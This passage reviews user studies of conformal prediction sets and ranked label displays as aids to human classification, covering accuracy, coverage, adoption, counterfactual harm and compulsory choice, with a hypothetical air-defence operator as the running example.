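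In all three groups, people took longer on cases for which the classifier produced larger sets, even if they did not see the sets. People and classifiers therefore tended to find the same cases hard. Sets saved the most time when they had a single member. This suggests that for an operator with only seconds to decide, a set would save time mainly on clear tracks and much less on ambiguous ones, where the operator needs help more.

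### Shorter displays or a signal of doubt

Cresswell and colleagues give two reasons why sets worked better than lists. The sets were shorter on average, and their varying length showed people how uncertain the classifier was. The trial could not separate these explanations, because every participant who saw sets of varying length also saw fewer labels on average.

Shorter displays could improve accuracy even if people ignored what the length means. The random guesser from *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* does ignore it. With the lists for emotions, it would be right in 94.4% ÷ 3, or about 31% of cases. With the conformal sets, it would be right in at least 91.8% ÷ 2.49, or about 37%, if coverage were the same for sets of every size. That gain of more than five points exceeds the 3.7 points that real participants gained. Participants did much better than random guessers,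 so the calculation shows only that a gain of this size is possible without using the length as a signal, not that participants ignored it.

In a follow-up test, Cresswell and colleagues used a less well-tuned version of RAPS on the emotions task and recruited 50 more people. The average set grew from 2.49 to 2.77 classes, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, closer to the 55.4% accuracy of people who always saw three classes. People did about equally well with both versions on sets of the same size, but the less well-tuned version produced fewer singletons, the sets on which people were most accurate. This fits the view that shorter displays help, but the 2.2-point drop could be due to chance, given the uncertainty in the two averages (1.2 and 1.3 points). They did not preregister this test or their other follow-up, and they make no claim of significance for either.

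The other follow-up used a weaker image classifier on the objects task. Its top label was correct 61.1% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the original, and the coverage of both displays was only about 80%. Switching from the weaker classifier to the original raised coverage by a similar amount for both displays, but it improved accuracy considerably for people with sets and less for people with lists. The original classifier produced many more sets with a single label, while the lists still showed three names for every photograph. A better classifier may therefore help its users less if the display cannot get shorter.

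In the main trial, sets also had their largest advantage over lists when they contained only one name. In those cases, people with a list saw the same name plus two others that were usually wrong. The advantage could arise because leaving out the two extra names makes the choice easier, or because showing only one name indicates that the classifier's confidence is fairly high.

In these cases, showing only the top label would have given people the same name as the set. Cresswell and colleagues did not include a group that saw only the top label, so their trial did not test whether sets are better than the single label most classifiers already display. A designer might get much of the benefit by showing one label and marking it as doubtful when the classifier is not confident. For the ambiguous aircraft track, an operator would then see "strike aircraft, uncertain" but would not learn that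 the main alternative is an airliner. The trial does not show how much that extra information helps, since people with lists of three also saw alternatives.

### How often people chose from the display

Cresswell and colleagues told participants how often the displays contained the right answer, then measured the adoption rate. The stated coverage differed slightly from the actual coverage on the test data, so the table gives both.

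| Task | Stated coverage | Lists: actual coverage | Lists: adoption rate | Sets: actual coverage | Sets: adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 94% | 95.0% | 97% | 94.1% | 95% |
| Emotions | 92% | 94.4% | 94% | 91.8% | 92% |
| Names | 98% | 98.3% | 99% | 98.2% | 99% |

Adoption of the sets was close to the stated coverage, while adoption of the lists was one to three points above it. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that varying lengths may help people judge when to trust the display, but the evidence for this is thin. Adoption of the lists about matched their actual coverage for emotions and was only two points above it for objects. A list of three also contains more classes than most of the sets, so a person who ignored the display would still choose a class in the list more often than one in the set.

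The adoption rate also hides most of the mistakes people made on emotions. People with sets chose a displayed candidate 92% of the time but were right only 59.1% of the time, so at least about a third of all their answers were wrong candidates from the set. The set lacked the right emotion in only about 8% of cases, so in at least about a quarter of all cases people had the right emotion in front of them and chose another candidate. These errors were much more common than sets that missed the right answer, and raising the coverage would not prevent them.

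People sometimes recognised that a display lacked the right answer. In the follow-up with the weaker image classifier, the displays contained the right object only about 80% of the time, yet people in both groups were right in about 85% of cases or more. In at least one case in twenty, they must have correctly chosen an answer that was not displayed. This is more encouraging than Babbar and colleagues' finding that people followed misleading sets on three photographs, but household objects are familiar. An operator who could not recognise an aircraft without help would find it harder to notice that its type was missing from the set.

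### Comparison with the classifier alone

On objects, all three groups, including the people who had no help, did better than the classifier's top label. On names and emotions, the classifier alone did better than all three groups. Accepting the top label every time would have been most accurate on those two tasks, but participants could not do this because sets with more than one label did not show which ranked first.

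The classifiers' training may explain some of this pattern. The emotion and name classifiers had trained on other examples from the same collections, so they could learn how the people who labelled those collections tended to choose between similar classes. Participants had only 20 practice examples. The image classifier had no training on its test collection, and people did better on that task. Participants also had no more information about each case than the classifiers had. A Navy operator may have extra information, such as an aircraft's reply to a friend-or-foe query, and could use it to choose between members of a set. The operator might then gain more from a set than these participants did, but the trial did not test this.

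Average accuracy also hid differences between classes. On objects, the classifier's accuracy varied more from class to class than unaided people's did (a standard deviation of 13.4 points against 7.8). For five classes on which the classifier did badly, including batteries, blankets and mobile phones, people with sets tended to do worse than people without help. For several others, such as backpacks and candles, the classifier was more accurate than people, and people with sets sometimes did better than either alone. If the same thing happened with aircraft, a classifier that was weak on airliners could make operators worse at recognising them, even if their overall accuracy improved. Some users may also benefit more from the sets than others, a possibility Cresswell examined in a later trial, reported in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*.

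Both displays in the trial were unranked, so its results do not apply to ranked lists. On emotions, a ranked list of three would have let people take the first name every time and match the classifier's accuracy, which was higher than theirs. On objects, a ranked list might have led people to accept the classifier's mistakes when their own first impression was correct. A designer would need a new experiment to know whether replacing a ranked list of aircraft types with prediction sets would help or hurt operators.

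The trial is also weak evidence about decisions under time pressure. Participants saw each photograph for only 0.22 seconds, but they could take as long as they liked to compare their memory of it with the candidates and answer. By contrast, someone tracking an approaching aircraft keeps receiving radar data but has less and less time to act on it. Under a real deadline, an operator might not have time to compare the members of a longer set, and would then have to guess among them or rely on a first impression.

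## An image-labelling experiment with clear and degraded images

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger experiment that included the two displays missing from Cresswell and colleagues' trial, a single top label and a ranked list. They also tested the displays on photographs of far lower quality than those used to calibrate the prediction sets.

They recruited 600 US adults online and analysed the answers of 599. Each person labelled 16 photographs from ImageNet, the collection with 1,000 classes, using one of four displays:

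- **No help:** only the photograph and a tool for searching the 1,000 labels.
- **Top label:** the classifier's highest-scoring label, with its softmax score.
- **Top ten:** the ten highest-scoring labels in ranked order, with their softmax scores.
- **Prediction set:** a RAPS set with a 95% coverage target, in ranked order but without scores.

Everyone had the search tool and could answer with any of the 1,000 labels. Pointing at a label brought up a typical photograph of that class. Participants earned $4 plus $0.25 for each correct answer. The screen showed a running total of their earnings, so they could probably tell whether their last answer was right.

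The classifier's top label was correct for 82.5% of clean ImageNet photographs, and its top ten labels contained the correct one for 97.9%. Zhang and colleagues calibrated the prediction sets on 25,000 clean photographs and chose the test photographs from another 25,000. Four of each participant's 16 photographs were clean, and the other 12 had artificial snow, frost, defocus blur, zoom blur or glass blur. These five lowered the top label's accuracy the most out of 15 kinds of corruption, and the researchers applied each at its maximum strength.

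### How the researchers sorted the photographs

Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by the classifier's cross-entropy loss, which here is the negative logarithm of the softmax score it gave to the correct label. They set the cutoff between easy and hard at 0.72, the median loss for clean photographs whose sets held more than one label. A loss of 0.72 corresponds to a score of about 0.49, so a photograph counted as easy if the classifier gave the correct label at least that score, and as hard otherwise.

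The researchers then divided the easy and hard photographs by the size of their prediction sets, using the median size in each group as the cutoff, so "smaller" and "larger" are relative to the group. The smaller sets for hard corrupted photographs held 30 labels on average, more than the larger sets for easy clean ones.

This gave eight groups, and the researchers chose ten photographs for each. They checked candidates by hand and rejected those with a wrong official label, a caption that revealed the answer, or many objects in view. The table shows how often each display contained the correct label for the chosen photographs.

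| Photographs | Set size group | Top label | Top ten | Prediction set | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, easy | Smaller | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.6 |
| Clean, easy | Larger | 100% | 100% | 100% | 19.5 |
| Clean, hard | Smaller | 40% | 100% | 90% | 8.0 |
| Clean, hard | Larger | 50% | 90% | 90% | 51.5 |
| Corrupted, easy | Smaller | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.0 |
| Corrupted, easy | Larger | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28.1 |
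| Corrupted, hard | Smaller | 0% | 60% | 90% | 30.1 |
| Corrupted, hard | Larger | 10% | 20% | 90% | 90.8 |

This sorting requires knowing the correct answer, so a system in use could not do it. A designer who wanted to show a single label for easy images and a set for hard ones would have to use the classifier's own scores to guess which images are easy.

### Accuracy with each display

People labelled 41% of the photographs correctly without help, 63% with the classifier's top label, 64% with its top ten labels and 66% with prediction sets. All three displays helped a great deal, and the choice between them made little difference on average. The next table shows the results separately for clean and corrupted photographs and adds the accuracy of the classifier's top label.

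| Photographs | No help | Top label | Top ten | Prediction set | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53% | 74% | 76% | 73% | 73% |
| Corrupted | 38% | 59% | 59% | 63% | 52% |

On corrupted photographs, people with any of the displays did better than both unaided people and the classifier alone. On clean photographs, people with a display did about as well as the classifier.

Prediction sets had a four-point advantage on corrupted photographs overall, although they did worse on the easy ones, because their gain on the hard ones was larger. The figures below are estimates from the researchers' statistical model, except for unaided accuracy on easy photographs, which is approximated from the other averages.

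| Corrupted photographs | No help | Top label | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | About 38% | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Hard, smaller sets (average 30 labels) | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Hard, larger sets (average 91 labels) | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On easy corrupted photographs, the classifier's top label was always correct. People shown prediction sets were about ten percentage points less accurate than people shown only that label, and the 95% intervals do not overlap (75.1% to 83.6% for sets, 85.5% to 93.4% for the top label). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the softmax scores helped people shown the top ten labels find the correct one. But half of these photographs had sets averaging 28 labels, so length may also explain why people with sets did worse. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because the ranked lists had scores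 and the sets did not.

On hard corrupted photographs, people shown prediction sets did better than people shown either of the other displays. With the smaller sets, they led people shown the top ten by about nine points, and the 95% intervals barely overlap. With the larger sets, they led by 21 points, but in that case people with no help did just as well as people with sets.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that longer sets do not reduce accuracy on corrupted photographs, since people were right 45.1% of the time with the smaller sets and 51.1% with the larger ones. But people without help were also much more accurate on the photographs that had larger sets. Compared with no help, the smaller sets raised accuracy by more than 21 points, while the larger ones did not raise it. It is therefore quite possible that longer sets were less useful, and that the photographs with larger sets showed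 objects that people find easier to recognise.

The results for clean photographs somewhat support this reading. On hard clean photographs with smaller sets, which averaged eight labels, people with sets were right 74.2% of the time, against 64.5% with the top ten and 55.6% with the top label. The intervals overlap, but observed accuracy was higher with the sets than with the top ten even though the top ten contained the correct label for all ten of these photographs and the sets for only nine. With the larger sets, which averaged 51.5 labels, accuracy fell to 52.8%.

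How useful sets are overall depends on how many images are hard. On corrupted photographs, sets did about 10 points worse than the top label when the photograph was easy and about 19 points better when it was hard. At those rates, sets are better if more than about a third of the images are hard. The classifier's top label was correct for only about 43% of all the photographs with these five corruptions, so well over a third of them must have been hard. More than half of the 25,000 clean test photographs, however, had sets with at most one label, for which the set and the top label look nearly the same. An operator with good sensor data would probably notice little difference between the two on most tracks.

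### Omitted labels and overlooked labels

People using a display can miss the correct label because the display omits it or because they overlook it. The table shows how often each happened on corrupted photographs. For hard photographs, the figures for overlooking are the display's coverage minus people's accuracy. These are minimums, and the true figures are higher if some people found the correct label with the search tool instead of the display.

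| Corrupted photographs | Display | Display omitted the correct label | Person overlooked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Top ten | 0% | 14% |
| Easy | Prediction set | 0% | 20% |
| Hard, smaller sets | Top ten | 40% | At least 24% |
| Hard, smaller sets | Prediction set | 10% | At least 45% |
| Hard, larger sets | Top ten | 80% | Unknown |
| Hard, larger sets | Prediction set | 10% | At least 39% |

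For the hard photographs with smaller sets, replacing the top ten with a set raised coverage by 30 percentage points but accuracy by only nine, so most of the extra correct labels shown did not lead to correct answers. The expert verifier from *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, who always recognises the correct label in a set, would have been right 90% of the time on both groups of hard photographs. The random guesser would have been right about 3% of the time with sets of 30 labels and 1% with sets of 91. Participants did far better than the guesser but still missed the correct label in many of the sets that contained it.

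People also often overlooked the correct label on clean photographs. Zhang and colleagues report that the correct label was on the screen for 80% of wrong answers from people shown the top ten labels and 60% from people shown prediction sets. The 60% figure is probably too low, because the coverage and accuracy they report for hard clean photographs imply more than 70%.

Studies of face recognition software have found similar problems. The software searches a database for faces that resemble a photograph, and a person then decides whether any of the candidates is a match. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors on more than 50% of searches for adults and more than 60% of searches for children. Passport officers who used the system in their daily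 work did no better than students.

In *Humans and Algorithms for Facial Recognition*, lists of 100 faces also led to fewer correct matches, more false matches, slower answers and lower confidence than shorter lists, for both experienced reviewers and novices. Correct answers tended to come quickly, while people whose search had failed often guessed. Comparing unfamiliar faces differs from naming an object, but an operator reading a long set of aircraft types might behave the same way. If so, an operator who did not spot the right type in the first few seconds would gain little from reading the rest.

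### Harm from mostly wrong lists

The ranked top-ten list lowered accuracy most on hard photographs with larger prediction sets. People were right 52.2% of the time without help and 30.1% of the time with the list. The list contained the correct label for only two of these ten photographs. Even if it had caused everyone to get both wrong, accuracy would have fallen by at most 20 points, and it fell by 22. At least part of the drop must have come from the other eight photographs, where the list lacked the correct label and some people missed an answer they would have found without it.

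A single wrong label reduced accuracy less. On the same photographs, people who saw only the top label were right 40.9% of the time, although that label was correct for only one in ten. About 60% of them described using the tree of labels to look for a better match, compared with fewer than 30% of people who saw the top ten labels or a prediction set. Perhaps a single wrong label is easy to reject, while a list of ten wrong labels often includes one that looks plausible in a blurred photograph.

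Zhang and colleagues also counted the people who took all their answers from the display. On clean photographs, 39% of people with the top label did this, compared with 95% with the top ten and 90% with sets. On corrupted photographs, the figures were 3%, 25% and 48%. The 48% does not necessarily show excessive reliance, because a set of 91 labels contains many of the names a person might think of anyway, and the sets had much higher coverage than the lists.

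*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found no measurable harm from a short list when the model was wrong. It tested people on difficult questions about which an AI model had low confidence. People who saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for people without help and 37.7% for the model alone. They did 17.4 points better than unaided people when the model was right. When it was wrong, they did 5.3 points better, but this difference was not statistically significant, so the list did not clearly help people catch the model's mistakes. Unaided people had fewer correct answers to lose in this experiment than in the group of photographs where the top ten did most damage.

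Ranking can also affect which candidates people examine. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an earlier experiment with fingerprint examiners, who normally receive a list of similar prints ranked by a search program. When researchers secretly shuffled the list, examiners spent more time on whichever print came first. For this reason, one fingerprint service is considering removing the scores and shuffling its lists, according to *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*. With a shuffled list, however, an operator in a hurry could no longer start with the candidate most likely to be right.

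### Strategies, completion times and prices

At the end of the experiment, participants could describe how they chose their labels. About 81% of those with a display said they had consulted it. The table shows four of the approaches they described.

| Approach | Top label | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at the display first, then checked it against their own judgement | 17% | 32% | 39% |
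| Formed their own view first, then looked at the display | 23% | 20% | 23% |
| Used the display only for difficult photographs | 8% | 25% | 10% |
| Relied only on their own judgement | 3% | 1% | 1% |

People with sets were the most likely to start from the display, so they may not have thought of a correct label that was missing from the set. This is a guess, since the researchers did not compare accuracy across strategies. Among participants who said they trusted the classifier, about half of those with the top ten gave more weight to high softmax scores, and half of those with sets concentrated on the first labels. These groups were small, at 35 and 26 people, but the answers suggest that some people treated a long set as a short ranked list.

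Participants took about 20 minutes on average to label the 16 photographs, or roughly 75 seconds each. Those given the top ten labels or a prediction set took slightly longer than those given the top label or no help. Zhang and colleagues do not report a time limit, so participants apparently had time to read through the sets and look at example photographs. The accuracy figures for sets of 30 or 91 labels are therefore weak evidence of how well people could use such sets in ten seconds.

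Participants also said how much of their earnings, up to $8, they would give up to have the same display for another 16 photographs. The table compares these amounts with how much more bonus money people with each display earned than people with no help.

| Display | Price people would pay | Extra bonus earned |
|---|---|---|
| Top label | $1.70 | $0.86 |
| Top ten | $1.84 | $0.88 |
| Prediction set | $1.78 | $0.98 |

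People were willing to pay about twice what each display was worth to them. They offered slightly more for the top ten than for sets, even though sets earned them slightly more, but the differences in price are well within the margin of error. Babbar and colleagues found that people trusted sets more, but people in this experiment showed no matching preference when they had to put a price on each display. Their preferences also give a designer little help in choosing between the three displays.

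### Limits of the evidence

Corrupting the photographs broke exchangeability, so nothing guaranteed that the sets would still contain the correct label 95% of the time. They happened to do so for the 40 corrupted photographs used, with coverage of 100% for the easy ones and 90% for the hard ones. But across the full collection of corrupted photographs from which the researchers chose these 40, average coverage was about 80%, and for glass blur it was 72%. The top ten contained the correct label for about 70% of photographs in both the full collection and the sample. The choice of photographs therefore favoured the sets over the ranked lists, and the sets' advantage might have been smaller with a random sample.

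Jessica Hullman, one of the researchers, wrote in a 2024 blog post that the team would ideally have tested sets whose stated coverage was false. She thinks the results apply mainly where sets lose coverage more slowly than other displays as conditions worsen, and she doubts that designers could know this in advance. The experiment does not show how people would respond to short sets that often omit the correct label, which an overconfident network can produce when image quality drops.

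Each group contained only ten photographs, so one or two unusual ones could change its result considerably. The statistical model allows for differences between participants but not between photographs, so its intervals show how much the results might vary with other people but not with other images. Unaided people were surprisingly accurate on the photographs with the longest sets, possibly because of the particular objects in those photographs.

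Another weakness of the comparison with ranked lists is that Zhang and colleagues adjusted the softmax scores before building the sets but showed the original scores to people with the top ten. With better-calibrated scores, these people might have realised that the whole list was doubtful. However, temperature scaling fitted on clean photographs might not have helped with such heavily corrupted images, and it would not have changed the ten labels.

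Better methods could make the sets smaller. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025) combines a classifier's scores for several altered copies of each image before building the set. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, this gave smaller sets than ordinary conformal prediction for every type of corruption tested. Zhang and colleagues suggest a simpler alternative, using the calibration photographs as extra training data for the classifier. They think the advantages of prediction sets are small enough that a better classifier might sometimes be more useful. The designer would still need other labelled examples to check the classifier's accuracy.

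The corruption also lowered people's unaided accuracy, from 53% on clean photographs to 38% on corrupted ones. In air defence, by contrast, the classifier's data could get worse while the operator's other information stayed the same. For example, jamming might distort a radar signal without affecting intelligence reports or the aircraft's distance from a civil air lane. Zhang and colleagues propose testing such cases, in which only the machine's accuracy suffers. Their closest existing test was the group of photographs with the longest sets, where people did fairly well without help and the classifier did badly. On those photographs, the sets didn't help people, and the ranked list made them much less accurate.

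## Experiments in which people must choose from the set

In the experiments described so far, participants could choose any class, including those the display didn't list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested a stricter system, in which people had to choose from the prediction set. They argue that when people can choose outside the set, they need to know when to do so to get good results, which is hard to learn. Requiring them to choose from the set removes that judgement, but it also guarantees a wrong answer whenever the set omits the true class, so a badly chosen cut-off does more damage.

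### Why a medium-sized set can work best

Under compulsory choice, a person's accuracy is the product of two numbers:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{true class in set}) \times P(\text{person picks it} \mid \text{true class in set})$$

A looser cut-off raises the first number because longer sets omit the true class less often. It usually lowers the second because the person has more candidates to confuse. The invented figures below are for 100 aircraft tracks of four possible types.

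| Average set size | Sets containing the true type | Person picks it when listed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 70 | 100% | 70 |
| 1.7 | 90 | 90% | 81 |
| 2.8 | 95 | 80% | 76 |
| 4.0 | 100 | 72% | 72 |

If each set contains one type, the operator must accept the classifier's top label, which is right for 70 tracks. If each set contains all four types, the operator gets no help and labels 72 correctly. With sets averaging 1.7 types, the operator and classifier together get 81 right. Raising coverage from 90% to 95% would reduce the number of correct answers by five in this example.

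### The study of 2,751 people

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez recruited 2,751 people online and collected 194,407 answers about 1,200 photographs with added visual noise. Each photograph belonged to one of 16 classes, such as airplane, boat or bear. People without help labelled 76.0% of the photographs correctly, and the classifier's top label was correct for 84.8%. The researchers published the answers as the ImageNet16H-PS dataset.

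The researchers used 120 of the photographs for calibration, which allows at most 120 different cut-offs. For each photograph, they worked out every set these cut-offs could produce and showed all of them to participants. This gave 19,200 pairs of photograph and set, or 16 per photograph, with about ten answers per pair. One version of the questionnaire required people to choose from the set, while the other included an "Other" option that let them name a class outside it. When a set was empty, people in both versions could choose from all 16 classes.

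Unlike in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people saw short and long sets for the same photographs, so a difference in accuracy between short and long sets cannot be due to easier photographs.

Ten answers per pair are too few to measure accuracy on each photograph separately, so the researchers grouped the photographs by difficulty. They looked only at sets that contained the true class, and left out sets with only one label because participants could then only answer correctly. People were more accurate with smaller sets, except on easy photographs, which they almost always labelled correctly whatever the set size. The pattern appeared in both the more accurate and the less accurate half of participants.

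People who had to choose from the set were also more accurate than people who could answer outside it, at every cut-off that gave competitive results. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain this by counting answers from people who could answer outside the set. These people gave fewer correct answers to photographs whose sets omitted the true class than wrong answers to photographs whose sets contained it. This count is only a partial explanation, because many of the wrong answers may have been other members of the set, and people who had to choose from the set could make the same mistake. The difference in overall accuracy is better evidence that the freedom to answer outside the set did more harm than good.

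Requiring people to choose from the set could also make them less accurate. In the follow-up by Cresswell and colleagues with a weaker image classifier, people who could answer from outside the sets were right more often than the sets contained the right object, so making them choose from those sets would have lowered their accuracy. Requiring the choice probably helps only if the sets rarely omit a correct answer that people would have found alone.

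### What the data can test about shorter sets

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez formalize the idea that shorter sets help as an assumption called monotonicity, which has an average and an individual version. Both versions compare two sets that contain the true class, where the smaller set is a subset of the larger.

- **Interventional monotonicity:** on average, people are at least as likely to answer correctly with the smaller set as with the larger one.
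- **Counterfactual monotonicity:** a particular person who answers correctly with the larger set would also have done so with the smaller one, and a person who fails with the smaller set would also have failed with the larger one.

Researchers can test interventional monotonicity by showing different sets to different people. The results on set size support the assumption for groups of photographs, but the assumption is about every photograph.

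No experiment can test counterfactual monotonicity directly, because nobody can answer the same question twice as if for the first time. An operator shown "strike aircraft, airliner" might wrongly choose strike aircraft, but might think about the object's size and choose airliner if the set also included "military transport". Such exceptions could exist without showing up in the averages, as long as the opposite effect was more common.

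### Searching for the best cut-off

Finding the most accurate of 120 cut-offs by trying each one on many people would take a great many answers. Counterfactual monotonicity makes the search much shorter, because one answer then gives results for several cut-offs:

- If the person is wrong and the set contained the true class, every longer set would also have led to a wrong answer.
- If the set omitted the true class, every shorter set would have omitted it too.
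- If the person is right, every shorter set that still contains the true class would also have led to a right answer, and every set that omits it to a wrong one.

The search begins with the middle cut-off, so each answer settles at least about half of the remaining cut-offs. About seven answers are enough to give a result for each of the 120. After each round, the method drops any cut-off that is clearly worse than another, then starts again with the rest.

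The usual measure of such a search is its regret, the number of correct answers lost compared with using the best cut-off from the start. With m cut-offs, the expected regret of standard methods after t of T planned answers grows no faster than $\sqrt{m\,t \log T}$. The new method lowers this bound to $\sqrt{t \log m \log T}$, which is much smaller when there are many cut-offs.

The researchers tested the method by replaying recorded answers to the 1,080 photographs left after calibration, and repeated this 30 times. The searches that used monotonicity lost clearly fewer correct answers than standard searches. They also found better cut-offs than an earlier method from the same group, which relied on a simplified model of how people choose.

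The researchers then deliberately broke the assumption by shuffling right and wrong answers among sets of different sizes. Even when they did this for every photograph, the search found a cut-off with a success rate only 3.8% below the best available. The method seems fairly robust, at least for these photographs. But it requires the true class after each answer, so a designer would run it during trials, where that class is known, and then fix the cut-off.

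### Compulsory choice over a series of actions

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a game about fighting a wildfire. Players see a map of burning and healthy tiles and choose which burning tile to deal with next. An AI agent scores every possible action, and the system allows only those whose scores are close enough to the best one. The rest appear faded, and the player cannot select them. Depending on how close the scores must be, the player may have anything from only the agent's first choice to every action.

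In 16,000 games with 1,600 participants, people who used the system scored about 30% better than people who played alone and just over 2% better than the agent alone. Most of the gain came from the agent's skill, since the agent alone played much better than unaided people. Still, the players improved on the agent's score, which people in many studies of human-AI pairs have failed to do. The game advances one step with each action, so the result is weak evidence about how people choose under a deadline.

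### Harm to people who would have been right alone

Requiring people to choose from the set can cause errors they would not have made alone, even if it raises average accuracy. In the example of 100 tracks, 10 of the sets at the best cut-off omit the true type. Suppose the operator would have recognised 4 of these 10 aircraft without help. Restricting the operator to the sets makes those 4 answers wrong but corrects 13 others, so the number of correct answers rises from 72 to 81.

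Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm. For an image x with true class y, where the person's unaided answer is ŷ, they define the harm from using a cut-off λ as

$$h_\lambda(x, y, \hat{y}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\{0,\ \mathbb{1}\{\hat{y} = y\} - \mathbb{1}\{\hat{Y}_\lambda = y\}\}\right]$$

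Here Ŷ_λ is the answer the same person would have given with the set, and 𝟙 equals 1 if the statement after it is true and 0 otherwise. Harm is possible only if the unaided answer was right. Average harm is the share of all cases in which the system turns a right answer into a wrong one.

Nobody can observe both answers from the same person, so estimating the harm requires an assumption. If counterfactual monotonicity holds, harm occurs exactly when the person would have answered correctly alone and the set omits the true class. In the example, this happens for 4% of tracks. A designer can calculate this rate from people's unaided answers before anyone uses the system.

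Interventional monotonicity, the version that experiments can test, gives only a range for the average harm H:

$$P(\text{right alone, class omitted}) \le H \le P(\text{right alone, class omitted}) + P(\text{wrong alone, class listed})$$

In the example, the set lists the true type for 22 aircraft that the operator would have misidentified alone, so the harm is between 4% and 26%. The upper limit can be far above the actual harm. A set of all 16 classes changes nothing, so it does no harm, but its upper limit equals the person's unaided error rate. For one classifier in the study, the upper limit was about 23% at every cut-off, close to the unaided error rate. A designer who relies only on the testable assumption may therefore be unable to show that the harm is small.

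To keep harm below a chosen limit, Straitouri and colleagues use a variant of conformal prediction. They take n labelled cases with unaided answers and, for each cut-off, count the share Ĥ in which the person was right but the set omits the true class. A cut-off is acceptable if

$$\frac{n\hat{H} + 1}{n + 1} \le \text{limit}$$

With 120 cases, a 5% limit allows at most five harmful omissions, and a 1% limit allows none. If a cut-off is acceptable, every looser one is too. The guarantee assumes counterfactual monotonicity and, like the coverage guarantee, holds on average over calibration samples.

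The researchers tested the method on two datasets of recorded answers. One contained only the unaided answers of 145 people, so the researchers used a simulated person to estimate how accurately people would choose from the sets. In the other, ImageNet16H-PS, real people had chosen from the sets. In both, every cut-off that removed any class caused some harm. On the noisiest photographs in the test, the cut-offs that gave the highest accuracy exceeded a 1% limit on harm, so keeping to the limit lowered accuracy somewhat. The researchers plot this loss as curves and do not give a single figure for it. The loss was minimal on clearer photographs.

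The definition treats all mistakes as equally bad, so mistaking an airliner for a strike aircraft counts the same as mistaking a military transport for one. Straitouri and colleagues suggest weighting errors by their consequences as future work, and a military system would need some weighting of this kind.

### Sets built for human accuracy

Even with the best cut-off, the classifier's ranking still determines which classes enter the set. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, show that this can rule out the best set. In their example, an image belongs to class A with probability 0.40, B with probability 0.35 and C with probability 0.25. When the true class is A, a person is equally likely to answer A, B or C. When it is B, the person answers B 60% of the time and A 40%, and when it is C, the person answers C 60% of the time and A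 40%. If the set excludes some classes, the example assumes that the person chooses among the remaining ones in the same relative proportions.

| Set shown | Correct if A is true | Correct if B is true | Correct if C is true | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| A, B | 50% | 60% | 0% | 41% |
| A, B, C | 33% | 60% | 60% | 49% |
| B, C | 0% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

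The best set leaves out A, the most likely class, because A confuses this person. Conformal prediction adds classes in order of their scores, so it cannot produce that set at any cut-off. The most accurate set can also be dangerous. If A were "airliner", the operator could not choose that label and would misidentify every airliner in such cases.

De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, which means that no fast method can solve every case if P and NP differ, as conjectured. Finding a set guaranteed to be reasonably close to the best is also NP-hard. This matters little in practice for short lists of classes, since 16 classes allow only 65,535 non-empty sets and a computer can try them all. For longer lists, they propose a shortcut that repeatedly adds whichever class most improves the person's predicted accuracy. It requires calibrated probabilities from the classifier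 and a record of which classes the person tends to confuse.

They tested the shortcut on simulated people, whose answers were modelled on recorded answers to noisy photographs from the same 16 classes. The table compares the shortcut with the best of four conformal methods.

| Noise level | Person alone | Classifier alone | Best conformal sets | Sets built for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
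| 95 | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| 110 | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| 125 | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

With either kind of set, the simulated people were much more accurate than the person or the classifier alone. Sets built for accuracy improved on conformal sets by at most 1.4 points. This gain may be overstated, because the simulated people followed exactly the model that the shortcut uses to predict their choices. But the researchers also favoured the conformal sets by picking the cut-offs that did best on the test photographs.

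In a separate simulation with artificial data, the accuracy-based sets were larger on average than the conformal ones, but they were two to three times less likely to show the true class together with the class the person most often mistook for it. The gain thus comes largely from separating pairs that the person confuses. If an operator confuses airliners with strike aircraft, such a system would often remove one of the two from the screen, so the classifier would decide between them instead of the operator.

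### Sets for several experts

*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) extends the requirement to choose from the prediction set to a group of experts. Each expert first answers without restriction. The method then drops experts whose answer lies outside the set, along with those whose answer is more likely wrong than right, judging by their past record. The remaining experts choose again from the set, and the majority decides.

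Paat and Shen simulated this with recorded answers to small photographs from ten classes. A single person was right 95.2% of the time, the strongest classifier 96.3%, and one person choosing from that classifier's sets 97.7%. Five people using the new method reached 98.5%. An existing method that combines five people's answers with the classifier's scores, without sets, reached 97.9%. Much of the improvement therefore came from having five people. The simulation assumes that people make mistakes independently. Operators who watch the same radar picture and talk to each other would often make the same mistake, so a majority vote would help less.

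### Sets that person and machine build together

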